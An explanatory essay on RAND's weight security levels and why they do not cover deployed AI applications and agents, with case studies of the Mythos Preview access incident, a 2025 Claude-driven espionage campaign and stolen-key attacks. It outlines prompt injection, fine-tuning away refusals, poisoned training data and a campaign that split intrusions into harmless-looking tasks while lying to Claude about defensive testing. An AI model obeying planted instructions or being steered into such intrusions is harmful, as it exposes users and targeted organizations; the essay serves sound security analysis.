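# Weight theft protection and the security of deployed AI applications and agents

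## What weight security levels measure and what they leave out

Weight theft protection is the branch of AI security concerned with stopping people from copying a trained AI model. A neighboring branch, the security of deployed AI applications and agents, deals with what people can get a running model to do. The best-known grading scale in the field measures protection against theft. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, set out the scale's five "security levels," SL1 to SL5, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). AI companies and policy writers now use the levels as shorthand. A phrase such as "secured to SL3" describes only how well a model is protected against theft, though it can sound like a judgment of everything a company does with AI.

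### Weights, APIs and agents

A trained large language model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, which are adjusted during training until the model predicts its training text well. For the largest models, the file is terabytes in size. Anyone with a copy, suitable chips and knowledge of the model's basic design can run the model without the developer's involvement.

Running a trained model is called *inference*. The model takes in text and computes a reply one *token*, or word fragment, at a time. Inference costs very little compared with training. In 2024 RAND cited reports that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and it put inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

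Most users reach the model through a chat page or an *API* (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sends back only the output. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can log it, refuse it or close the account that sent it.

An *agent* is a model connected to tools that let it read files, run code, send messages or change other systems. A coding agent, for instance, might open a company's source code, edit it and run the tests. Because of these tools, an agent that goes wrong can do more harm than a chatbot that writes a bad paragraph. It can delete a database or email a password to a stranger.

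### Five attackers, 38 routes, five levels

RAND's team, led by Sella Nevo, interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Companies had begun to promise security proportionate to their models' capabilities, and RAND wanted outsiders to be able to tell what those promises meant.

RAND defines five categories of attacker "operational capacity," OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defines each security level by the category it should stop.

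| Attacker category | Resources for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 likely stops them |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most of them |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | SL3 likely stops them |
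| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, help from a state | SL4 likely stops most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them |

RAND puts disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs together in OC3 because they are about equally hard to defend against, though they have almost nothing else in common.

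Dollar figures from 2024 also become outdated. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes giving a set of hacking exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Human participants with AI help had almost never solved the harder ones. The agent solved every exercise in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The exercises were not defended networks, so this result doesn't show that an amateur can now steal weights from an AI laboratory. But $1,000 and a few days surely buy a more capable attack than they did when the experts gave their estimates.

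RAND lists 38 ways, or "attack vectors," such attackers could reach the weights, and sorts them into nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary computer attacks: running unauthorized code on a company's machines, abusing its credentials, breaking its access control system, and bypassing that system, for example through a forgotten backup. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual ways into data or networks (such as reading a secret key from a chip's electrical emissions), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. The list ranges from phishing emails to military takeover. As a precedent for a takeover, RAND cites the soldiers who broke into data centers across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup.

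The experts then scored each route for each attacker category. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of succeeding, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with SL1 defenses. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain.

RAND uses these scores to assign defenses to security levels. A defense against a given attack route belongs in the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that route.

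One route in RAND's table is "vendors with access to information," in which an attacker breaks into an outside firm that holds a company's data or can access its systems. The US Office of Personnel Management lost millions of security-clearance files after attackers stole a subcontractor's credential. The route scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. The first score above 1 is at OC3, so the measures against it go into SL3, where RAND bars every third-party service from the weights and requires any supplier who could reach sensitive material to match the company's own security.

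The procedure is less mechanical than this makes it look, because repeated rounds of expert comment shaped the final lists alongside the scores, as RAND explains. A general review of vendors' security already appears at SL2. "Prompt-triggered code execution," in which an attacker words a request so that a model runs code it should not, scores 2 even for amateurs. That score would place its countermeasures in SL1, but the measures aimed at manipulated prompts begin only at SL2. A route that scores 1 can still give an attacker as much as a one-in-five chance against a weakly defended company, by the experts' own estimate, yet the level meant to stop that attacker can omit specific defenses against it.

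RAND also wrote a *benchmark* for each level, a list of concrete measures that it estimates to be the minimum. The benchmarks require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4, and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unattainable, a gap that the later SL5 Standard is meant to fill. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not at all about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND therefore calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime."

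### The stated scope

RAND limits its work to "theft, copying, or mimicry of the weights of frontier AI models." Mimicry here mainly means distillation, which is training a second model on the first one's outputs.

The team acknowledges the importance of keeping a model's architecture, training data and source code confidential, but does not cover them. It also leaves out integrity (whether someone has tampered with the model), availability (whether the model stays up and running), "the misuse of legitimate APIs," and plans for limiting the harm after a theft. It excludes models whose weights are already public, since protecting one copy doesn't help when anyone can download the file.

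RAND gives two reasons for singling out the weights, the first of which is risk. The weights are the product of the computing power, data, and improvements in method that make a frontier model hard to build. Someone who steals them needs only enough computing power for inference and knowledge of the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

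The second reason is that a model's weights are easier to protect than its architecture or training data. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Training data often comes from public sources. Weights are huge, and hardly anyone who works with a model needs to read the raw file, so a simple physical defense is to limit how fast data can leave. Among the options at SL3, RAND describes a server that accepts any code from approved researchers but sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to copy. RAND advises a wide margin because a compressed or partial copy might serve a thief nearly as well, but even a copy a tenth the size would take about 28 years.

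This second argument does not apply to deployed applications. Dangerous instructions can fit on a page, and a stolen password is even shorter, so a limit on the rate of outgoing data that would make a terabyte take centuries to steal would let either through almost immediately.

The boundary between weight theft and application attacks is less clear than the scope statement suggests, because some prompt injection falls on each side. Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, which the model follows as if it were its user's instruction. RAND excludes "prompt injection unrelated to code execution" as unlikely to form part of a weight theft, so an email assistant that obeys a hidden line in a message and forwards the whole inbox is out of scope. Prompt injection that leads to running code is in scope, as in RAND's case of MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn users'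 math questions into Python code. An attacker manipulated the model into writing code that exposed the application's environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep their keys.

Two more of the 38 routes begin with permission. One is the vendor route above. The other, "organizationally approved access," covers cases where a company's leaders agree to let an outsider in, perhaps secretly or for payment. An attack is therefore in scope if it can lead to a copy of the weights, even if the attacker has a valid login. Using the same login to ask the model for help with a crime is out of scope.

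One part of the SL3 benchmark does cover how the model is used. At that level, RAND wants companies to monitor queries and block those that try to talk the model out of its restrictions, ask about dangerous content, or look like distillation. A company that implemented the whole benchmark would therefore gain some protection against misuse. The security level doesn't measure how much, because the scale grades resistance to theft and doesn't test how often the model answers harmful requests.

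### How readers come to mistake the grade

Some of the confusion comes from RAND's own wording. SL1 is defined as "A system that can likely thwart amateur attempts." The other four definitions follow the same pattern, and none of the five mentions weights. Definitions are often quoted outside their report, and a reader who sees these alone could reasonably assume that "system" includes the chatbot and the agents. The report's subtitle, *Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models*, adds to the confusion, because the misuse it refers to is chiefly what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The same phrase appears in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, which describes protecting weights from "theft and misuse."

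Other readers have described the levels more broadly than RAND does. *Picking AI's Brain*, a client note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the 38 routes lead to both the weights and "the training data underpinning the AI model," which RAND had expressly excluded. The slip is small, but it extends a scale meant for one asset to a second. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of a grading of AI companies' safety practices, calls SL2, SL3 and SL4 "security standards," a status that RAND disclaims.

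The confusion more often comes from a heading. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of a dozen company policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists "model weight security" and "model deployment mitigations" as separate elements. In a template policy, however, METR puts the SL3 goals under the heading of security mitigations, beside safety mitigations such as input and output monitoring. A hurried reader could conclude that a company at SL3 has dealt with security as a whole. But SL3 does not measure protection against prompt injection, which is also a security problem in the usual sense when it targets, for example, a customer's email assistant.

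RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renames the 2024 security levels "weight SLs" to distinguish them from a new scale for protecting research know-how. It notes that a company might reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales.

Among companies, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most instructive case because it reflects a clear understanding of the scale. It separates security mitigations from deployment mitigations, and it explains in a footnote that it borrows RAND's goals but not its lists of measures. Even so, it uses the levels for more than weight theft. It applies them to unauthorized modification of weights, which is a matter of integrity, and to models that could speed up or automate AI research. For those models, it concedes that RAND's framework "is not specifically designed to address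 this case" but calls it the most useful reference available.

The company also adds its own grade, "Security level 2+," which is SL2 with further measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends this grade for models that could give people of low to medium means real help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the change "raises the security bar for misuse risks." This is accurate if it means that models with dangerous uses get stronger protection against theft, but it can just as easily be read as a higher bar against misuse.

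The difference matters most for these models. Google DeepMind justifies stopping at level 2+ partly by arguing that the people likely to gain the most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. This reasoning is sound for theft, but those people don't need to steal the model if they can open an account and get the same help through the API. To address that danger, the company relies on safety training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification, and it judges case by case whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The policy assigns numbered levels only to protection against theft, not to these safeguards.

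## Keeping weights secret and keeping a model's use safe

Google DeepMind has separate measures against theft and misuse because the two threaten different goals. *Weight confidentiality* is the goal of keeping anyone unauthorized from obtaining a copy of the weights. *Use control* is the goal of ensuring that a running model serves only permitted people and purposes, and takes only permitted actions. David Clark and David Wilson drew a similar distinction in computer security in 1987, between keeping data secret and keeping people from changing it improperly.

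Weights can leave the developer's premises and remain confidential, as long as the developer has authorized the move and nobody else gets a copy. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of models sold as online services, describes one such arrangement, common in finance, healthcare and government, in which the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits.

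Control over a model's use can fail even when its weights stay secret. The wrong person might get access by logging in with a customer's stolen password. A paying customer might ask for help with a harmful purpose, such as writing ransomware. A prompt injection might cause an unwanted action, such as making an email assistant forward messages that its user only wanted summarized.

Zhou and colleagues list a model's behavior, meaning the policies it should follow, as an asset separate from its weights. Use control is somewhat wider than behavior because it also includes limits outside the model, such as an email account that lets the assistant write drafts but not send them. These outside limits matter because a model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any text from strangers as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in current models enforces the difference in authority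 between these sources.

The two goals also differ in whether a developer can recover from a failure. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that nobody can feasibly reverse a release of weights. When use control fails, the developer can close an account or repair a filter.

### Four combinations

A model's weights may be secret or public, and someone may or may not control its use, which gives four combinations.

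| | Use controlled | Use not controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Weights secret | A commercial model behind an API, with account checks, filters and limits on what its agents can do | A commercial model whose customers can train away its refusals |
| Weights public | A downloaded model that works as a hospital's appointment assistant and can read one calendar | The same downloaded model on a stranger's own computer |

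A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still lose control of its use, even when it offers the model only through a commercial API. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new examples, to remove the safety training from Llama-2, whose weights Meta had published. They then did the same to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI offered to customers. OpenAI's weights stayed secret, but the researchers had a version of the model that no longer refused as intended. NTIA notes that an API provider has ways to counter this, such as moderating the data that customers send.

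According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the publisher of an open-weight model cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source, and users can remove the safety features. However, the framework adds that the largest open models take substantial resources and expertise to run and modify, so for these models the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

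Both examples in the bottom row of the table use the same file, so use control depends on the deployment, and one deployment can be strict while another has no limits. A single stolen copy is enough to end the weights' confidentiality, no matter how well the other copies are protected.

### A perfect vault and a public model in a cage

Protecting a model's weights from theft does not stop people from misusing the model through its API. Suppose a company secures its weights so well that no state could steal them, but lets anyone use the model through an API with no account checks, filters or refusals. A fraudster could still have the model write phishing emails, and a beginner could have it write malware and explain each step.

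The vault would still have some value, because the company could later start refusing some requests. The example is also slightly inconsistent, because "anything" includes distilling the model. RAND counts distillation among its 38 routes, and at SL3 it limits how many requests one set of credentials can make. So even a company that cared only about theft, in RAND's broad sense, would have to restrict use a little.

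At the hospital in the table, only reception staff can log in to the assistant. It can read one calendar and propose appointments, which a person must confirm, and it has no internet connection. Because the model's weights are public, an attacker can download the same model and practice on it until some wording makes it misbehave, which is a real disadvantage of open weights. But no wording can give the assistant permissions beyond those set in the hospital's software, so the likely damage is a bad proposal, which a receptionist can reject.

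The hospital's precautions don't affect a stranger who runs the model at home. To address this, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers of open models to go beyond access controls and build protections into the model itself, though it describes the available methods as early-stage and technically demanding.

### What a theft takes away

The examples show that a company can achieve either goal without the other, at least for a while. Over a longer period, controlling how a closed model is used depends on keeping its weights secret.

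After a theft, the developer's own service keeps its safeguards, but the filters, account checks, monitoring and usage limits don't apply to the stolen copy because they run on the developer's servers. Refusal training is part of the weights, so the stolen copy includes it, but the thief can fine-tune it away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that stolen closed weights would pose risks similar to those of open weights, "but potentially without any of the mitigations." A developer planning an open release can prepare the model for use without the developer's servers, but the victim of a theft has no chance to do so. Closed models are also more capable on average.

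Keeping the weights secret is therefore necessary for lasting control over how a closed model is used. The protections work normally until the weights are stolen, but after that the developer can't fix the thief's copy. Even perfect secrecy may help only temporarily, since *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that others can replicate a model or build an equivalent independently. Secrecy also isn't sufficient, as the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment showed.

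### The criticism as an argument

Critics of the security levels can accept all of this, including the importance of preventing theft. Their complaint concerns what a level leaves out, and in its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. The security levels certify only resistance to weight theft.
2. Serious harm can occur without any theft.
3. The controls that prevent such harm are mostly different from those that prevent theft.
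4. People may read a high level as general assurance, or a company may pursue one at the expense of other protections.
5. Therefore abuse through authorized access, prompt injection, compromised integrations (the standing connections between agents and other systems) and misuse inside AI companies need standards of their own.

#### Do the levels cover only theft?

RAND meant its security levels to cover only the protection of weights, and it excludes API misuse from their scope. If people use a level to judge whether a model's use is safe, the fault is theirs and not RAND's, but the level still doesn't measure that. The word "certify" is also too strong, because RAND disclaims any compliance regime.

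A more serious objection is that the levels have started to cover more than protecting weights. At SL2, RAND already includes training the model on examples of known attacks, though it considers such AI-specific measures less reliable than most of the others. At SL3, it rules out any separate API that would let people use a sufficiently capable model without the usual monitoring. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and is meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of models, research, inputs and outputs. Under it, organizations must hold all outside data in a staging area until they have screened it for poisoned training examples and jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

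However, the draft describes a network with no external connections, meant for development, training and internal deployment, so a customer's email assistant is outside it. Thiergart and colleagues also let each organization set its own detection thresholds, and they acknowledge that the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

RAND's benchmarks set no pass mark for how well a company's assistant resists planted instructions, so an assessor could not deny the company SL3 because its assistant obeyed too many of them. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard similarly focuses on weight theft. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the test is whether the company is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights."

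#### Can serious harm occur without theft?

In a public comment, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) cites an analysis of ClawHub, a marketplace for "skills," add-ons that give an agent new abilities. The security firm Koi.ai found that 824 of about 10,700 skills, or nearly 8 percent, were malicious or unauthorized. These skills secretly gave their creators access to everything the agent could reach, and no attacker needed a model's weights. The figure doesn't include how many people installed the skills, but anyone who did had a compromised system.

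Harm can also begin during training. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from that text, and users could then bypass its guardrails.

The main objection is that the theft of a frontier model could do far more harm than a malicious skill, which harms the people who install it. A stolen model would give a hostile state or criminal group unrestricted use for as long as they liked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so the public record of harm comes almost entirely from other routes. But that record is evidence of how often harm occurs and provides little evidence of how severe a theft would be. It could also miss successful thefts, since spies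 would not announce them.

Measured losses from attacks on AI applications would help decide the matter, as would tests of how much more a dangerous project gains from an unrestricted copy of a model than from a well-guarded API. The premise requires only that the harm be *serious*, and it is serious when a stranger gains access to everything a company's agent can reach. The objection is better understood as an argument about which danger deserves more money.

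#### Are the controls mostly different?

Many of RAND's security measures clearly address only weight theft. At SL3, for example, RAND allows at most 20 people to copy the weights and calls for searching the premises for unauthorized devices about once a month. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they have no effect on a customer who asks the model for malware.

The attackers differ too. According to Zhou and colleagues, the attacker in model stealing research is a user and the victim is the provider. In prompt injection research, the user is innocent and the attacker is a third party who may have no account with the provider, so account checks don't stop the attack.

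Ordinary security can help both to keep weights secret and to keep a model's use safe. Strong authentication, access logs, insider threat programs and a second person's approval hinder an employee who wants to abuse a model as well as one who wants to steal it. RAND's SL3 benchmark also calls for suspending accounts that send severely malicious queries. The overlap is probably large for misuse by staff and small for prompt injection.

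One could mark which risks each SL3 measure reduces. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a related matrix in *AI Security Priorities*, which sets objectives such as isolation and supervision against components such as hardware, models and data. But counting the marks would treat a trivial measure as equal to a vital one. Trying the same prompt injections on assistants from companies at different security levels would be more informative. If the attacks succeeded less often at higher levels, with similar models and permissions, that would be evidence against the premise.

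#### Do the levels mislead people or divert effort?

These are separate claims. The first has some support, since even people close to the levels describe them broadly. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls them "security thresholds for AI systems," and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that it must be impossible for anyone to manipulate or take over increasingly autonomous systems. A reader could easily expect such a level to cover prompt injection. Still, loose wording doesn't prove that anyone made a bad decision because of it. A survey of legislators and corporate buyers on what "SL3" covers would be better evidence, especially if they also reported which checks they had skipped as a result.

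On the second claim, RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework may distract an organization from its specific security needs. The research evidence, however, suggests the opposite. Zhou and colleagues classified 120 studies and found that 44.2 percent concentrated on whether models behave as they should. They included only a representative selection of the studies on this topic, so they say its true share is at least that high.

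Gekker and colleagues, including two of the people who developed RAND's levels, asked experts to rank priorities. The experts put a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first, but they also took use control seriously. They ranked permission frameworks for agents third, just ahead of hardware protection for weights and other components while in use, and well ahead of a tamper-proof module for storing weights, which came eighth. The group was small, with 14 people at the main workshop.

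The critics' case is stronger on integrity, which means preventing secret changes to a model. Banerjee and Aarne observe that RAND's threat model and security levels cover confidentiality, but no equivalent framework exists for integrity. Papers and rankings don't show what companies spend, though. Only a company's budgets and staffing from before and after it adopted a target security level could show whether theft protection took resources from other work.

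#### Does it follow that each risk needs its own standard?

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that separate standards would work better than widening the existing scale or labeling it more clearly. Cisco (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from similar facts. It compares existing AI security frameworks, finds most of their coverage partial, and proposes a single integrated framework. Cisco sells security products, so it has a clear commercial interest in the answer. *AI Security Priorities* likewise discloses that some of its co-authors' companies could profit from more standards and audits.

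Gekker and colleagues offer support for both sides. They propose standards for detecting prompt injections spread over several turns of a conversation, and list these separately from standards for weight security levels. But they also warn that measures developed in isolation can create "false confidence."

Narrow standards can be written. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes one for the risk reports that companies must produce about their own use of models, designed to satisfy laws in California and New York as well as the EU's code of practice. The think tank proposed it because rules for external deployment may miss a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. The case for replacing narrow standards with a single broad one would be stronger if attacks often came through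 gaps between them, and weaker if a good overall grade hid serious weaknesses.

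## Abuse through accounts and authorized access

*Authorized access* means using a model through a channel its developer set up, such as an account, an API key (a password for programs) or a partner's system. Reports of its abuse often conflate three different failures.

An authorized user may use a system for a forbidden purpose, as when a paying customer asks a coding agent to break into a bank. An outsider may use someone else's valid credentials, such as an API key that a programmer left in published code. A partner's system may also let in people who should not have access, for instance when a firm that tests unreleased models lets its staff share a login.

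The developer has different evidence in each case. A paying customer may be exactly who the account says, so the developer can infer their purpose only from the requests. With a stolen key, the requests may look ordinary but come from the wrong person. A partner may hide its individual users, so the developer sees only traffic from a company it trusts. Fake accounts are an intermediate case, because the user does hold the account but lied to get it.

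### Mythos Preview and a contractor's login

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from general release because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), a program called Project Glasswing gave a dozen launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 other organizations access to the model for defensive work.

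Two weeks later, on April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, and also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup, to work out where the model was.

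Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment. It had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. On April 23, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg's reporting that the group of users still had access.

In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that the group kept to simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of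 its investigation.

The accounts also differ on how much the contractor's login mattered. The Next Web emphasizes an educated guess at the model's web address, based on the addresses of Anthropic's other models. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, quotes a security executive as saying that the users reportedly just changed a model name. If so, the login was probably valid for some Anthropic models, and nothing checked whether it was valid for this one. Checking each request against a list of which users may run which models would fix that. But if the contractor had permission to use Mythos and lent out the login, that check would not have helped, and someone would have had to notice that several people were using one account.

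A higher security level would not by itself have kept the group out. Nobody has reported that the weights were stolen, and Anthropic could have protected them more strictly without disabling the contractor's login.

RAND's security levels already include controls on vendors and credentials, which could have helped if Anthropic had applied them to access as well as to weights. The Next Web attributes the failure to a gap between Anthropic's controls and its vendor's. RAND's SL3 rule that suppliers match the developer's own security is meant to close such a gap.

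The reply depends on a change of scope, though. An assessor who grades resistance to theft has little reason to inspect a vendor that can only send prompts. Some of the controls against theft also fit this kind of access poorly. RAND lets at most 20 people copy the weights at SL3, but Anthropic was offering Mythos to dozens of organizations so that their staff would use it. David Lindner, a security chief quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, estimated that thousands of people probably had access and said a leak was bound to happen. Strong logins and vendor reviews still make sense for a group that large, but a short list of trusted people does not.

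### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the espionage case, the attackers had accounts and lied about what they were doing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

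An operator named a target. The group's software then split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

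Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. We cannot infer from this share how many of the intrusions would have failed without Claude, since people chose the targets and decided what to steal, and most of the tools were ordinary open-source ones. Claude also made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The figures come from Anthropic alone, which could see only what happened on its own service.

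Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity, in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so there is no way to tell how long the deception worked.

Raising Anthropic's security from SL3 to SL4 or SL5 would not have helped stop these intrusions, because the attackers sent requests and received answers like any other customer. RAND's SL3 benchmark does call for monitoring queries and suspending malicious accounts, which is much closer to what ended the campaign. But a company could follow that advice and still miss an attack split into requests that each look harmless.

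Theft protection did matter indirectly, since account bans have no effect on a stolen copy.

### Stronger cases in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen API keys. The hacktivist wrote a system that searched public software packages for exposed keys and tested whether they worked. It also switched between keys so that its traffic blended in with that of the keys' legitimate owners.

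The hacktivist targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organizations, and broke into at least 14. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a site where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

One person with stolen keys had better numbers than the state-sponsored team of 2025, but the two are hardly comparable because their targets were so different. The hacktivist got into at least four websites through a flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, while the earlier group went after major technology companies and governments. The hacktivist case is still stronger evidence of what stolen credentials allow than the Mythos story, because its scale is large and Anthropic describes the work in detail, whereas the Mythos story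 depends heavily on one anonymous source.

Anthropic's customers had leaked the keys, and Anthropic's own systems had not. A security level rates the developer's security, so even an SL5 company can have a customer who publishes a working key by mistake. Better credential rules would help here only if the developer also applied them to customers, for example by issuing keys that expire quickly or work from only a few network addresses.

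In a second operation described in the same report, a Russian espionage actor used Claude to build phishing sites, run commands on victims' machines and rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The actor took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. As in 2025, a higher security level would not have changed the attacker's access to Claude.

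A group of Russian-speaking criminals set out to reach an unreleased model, as the Mythos users reportedly had. They attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model, all of which failed. The attempt supports extending vendor controls to cover access, since criminals have evidently noticed that a supplier can be an easier way to a restricted model than its developer.

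### Controls on people, requests and accounts

Developers rely on *misuse protections*, which include refusal training, filters, account checks and monitoring. Each uses different evidence, and the cases above show where each one fails.

Developers can use identity checks to find out who is behind an account. Anthropic can require one when it sees signs of resold access or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. A check at signup doesn't stop someone from using a key stolen later, and it may not establish everything the developer needs to know. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026)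 explains.

*Tiered access* gives more capable or less restricted models to people who have passed stricter checks. OpenAI's program for security professionals had three levels in the GPT-5.5 period, which OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* sets out:

| Level | Intended use |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Writing, reviewing and patching code securely |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defensive work, such as analyzing malware and confirming that a flaw is real |
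| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorized attacks on systems, such as penetration testing, with stronger verification and account controls |

From June 1, 2026, individual users of the most permissive models also had to turn on phishing-resistant login, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*. This is a sensible defense against stolen passwords, but it would not stop a contractor from logging in and letting a friend use the account.

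Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's attempt to verify many defenders with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations. Limiting access leaves fewer logins to steal, but it also excludes defenders who could use the help.

Anthropic later released Fable for general use. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes it as having the same underlying capabilities as Mythos, with more guardrails and filters. Those filters are therefore most of what prevents someone with an ordinary account from using Mythos's hacking skills.

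Many such filters are *classifiers*, programs trained to recognize and block dangerous requests or answers. They can stop a request even when the account is genuine, but they have trouble when the harm comes from a combination of requests, as in the espionage campaign. They also block legitimate work, and Anthropic admits that many Fable users have complained about this.

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. It might have slowed the espionage group, which ran several operations per second, but a determined user can spread the work across many accounts. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which is less than many ordinary users send in a morning.

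Monitoring across accounts addresses this weakness but requires the developer to keep data for a while. Anthropic began retaining data for 30 days with Fable 5, because serious misuse can extend over many sessions and stolen credentials are hard to detect without a record of normal traffic. Customers in regulated industries objected, and *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the records can stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated systems search the records for signs of misuse or stolen credentials and send any warnings to the customer, with no human review by Anthropic.

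OpenAI has tested a similar system that sends the company a narrow safety signal but not the prompts or responses, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Anthropic's arrangement works well when a bank's key has been stolen, because the bank is well placed to recognize traffic that isn't its own. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the culprit. Its effectiveness therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts into the program.

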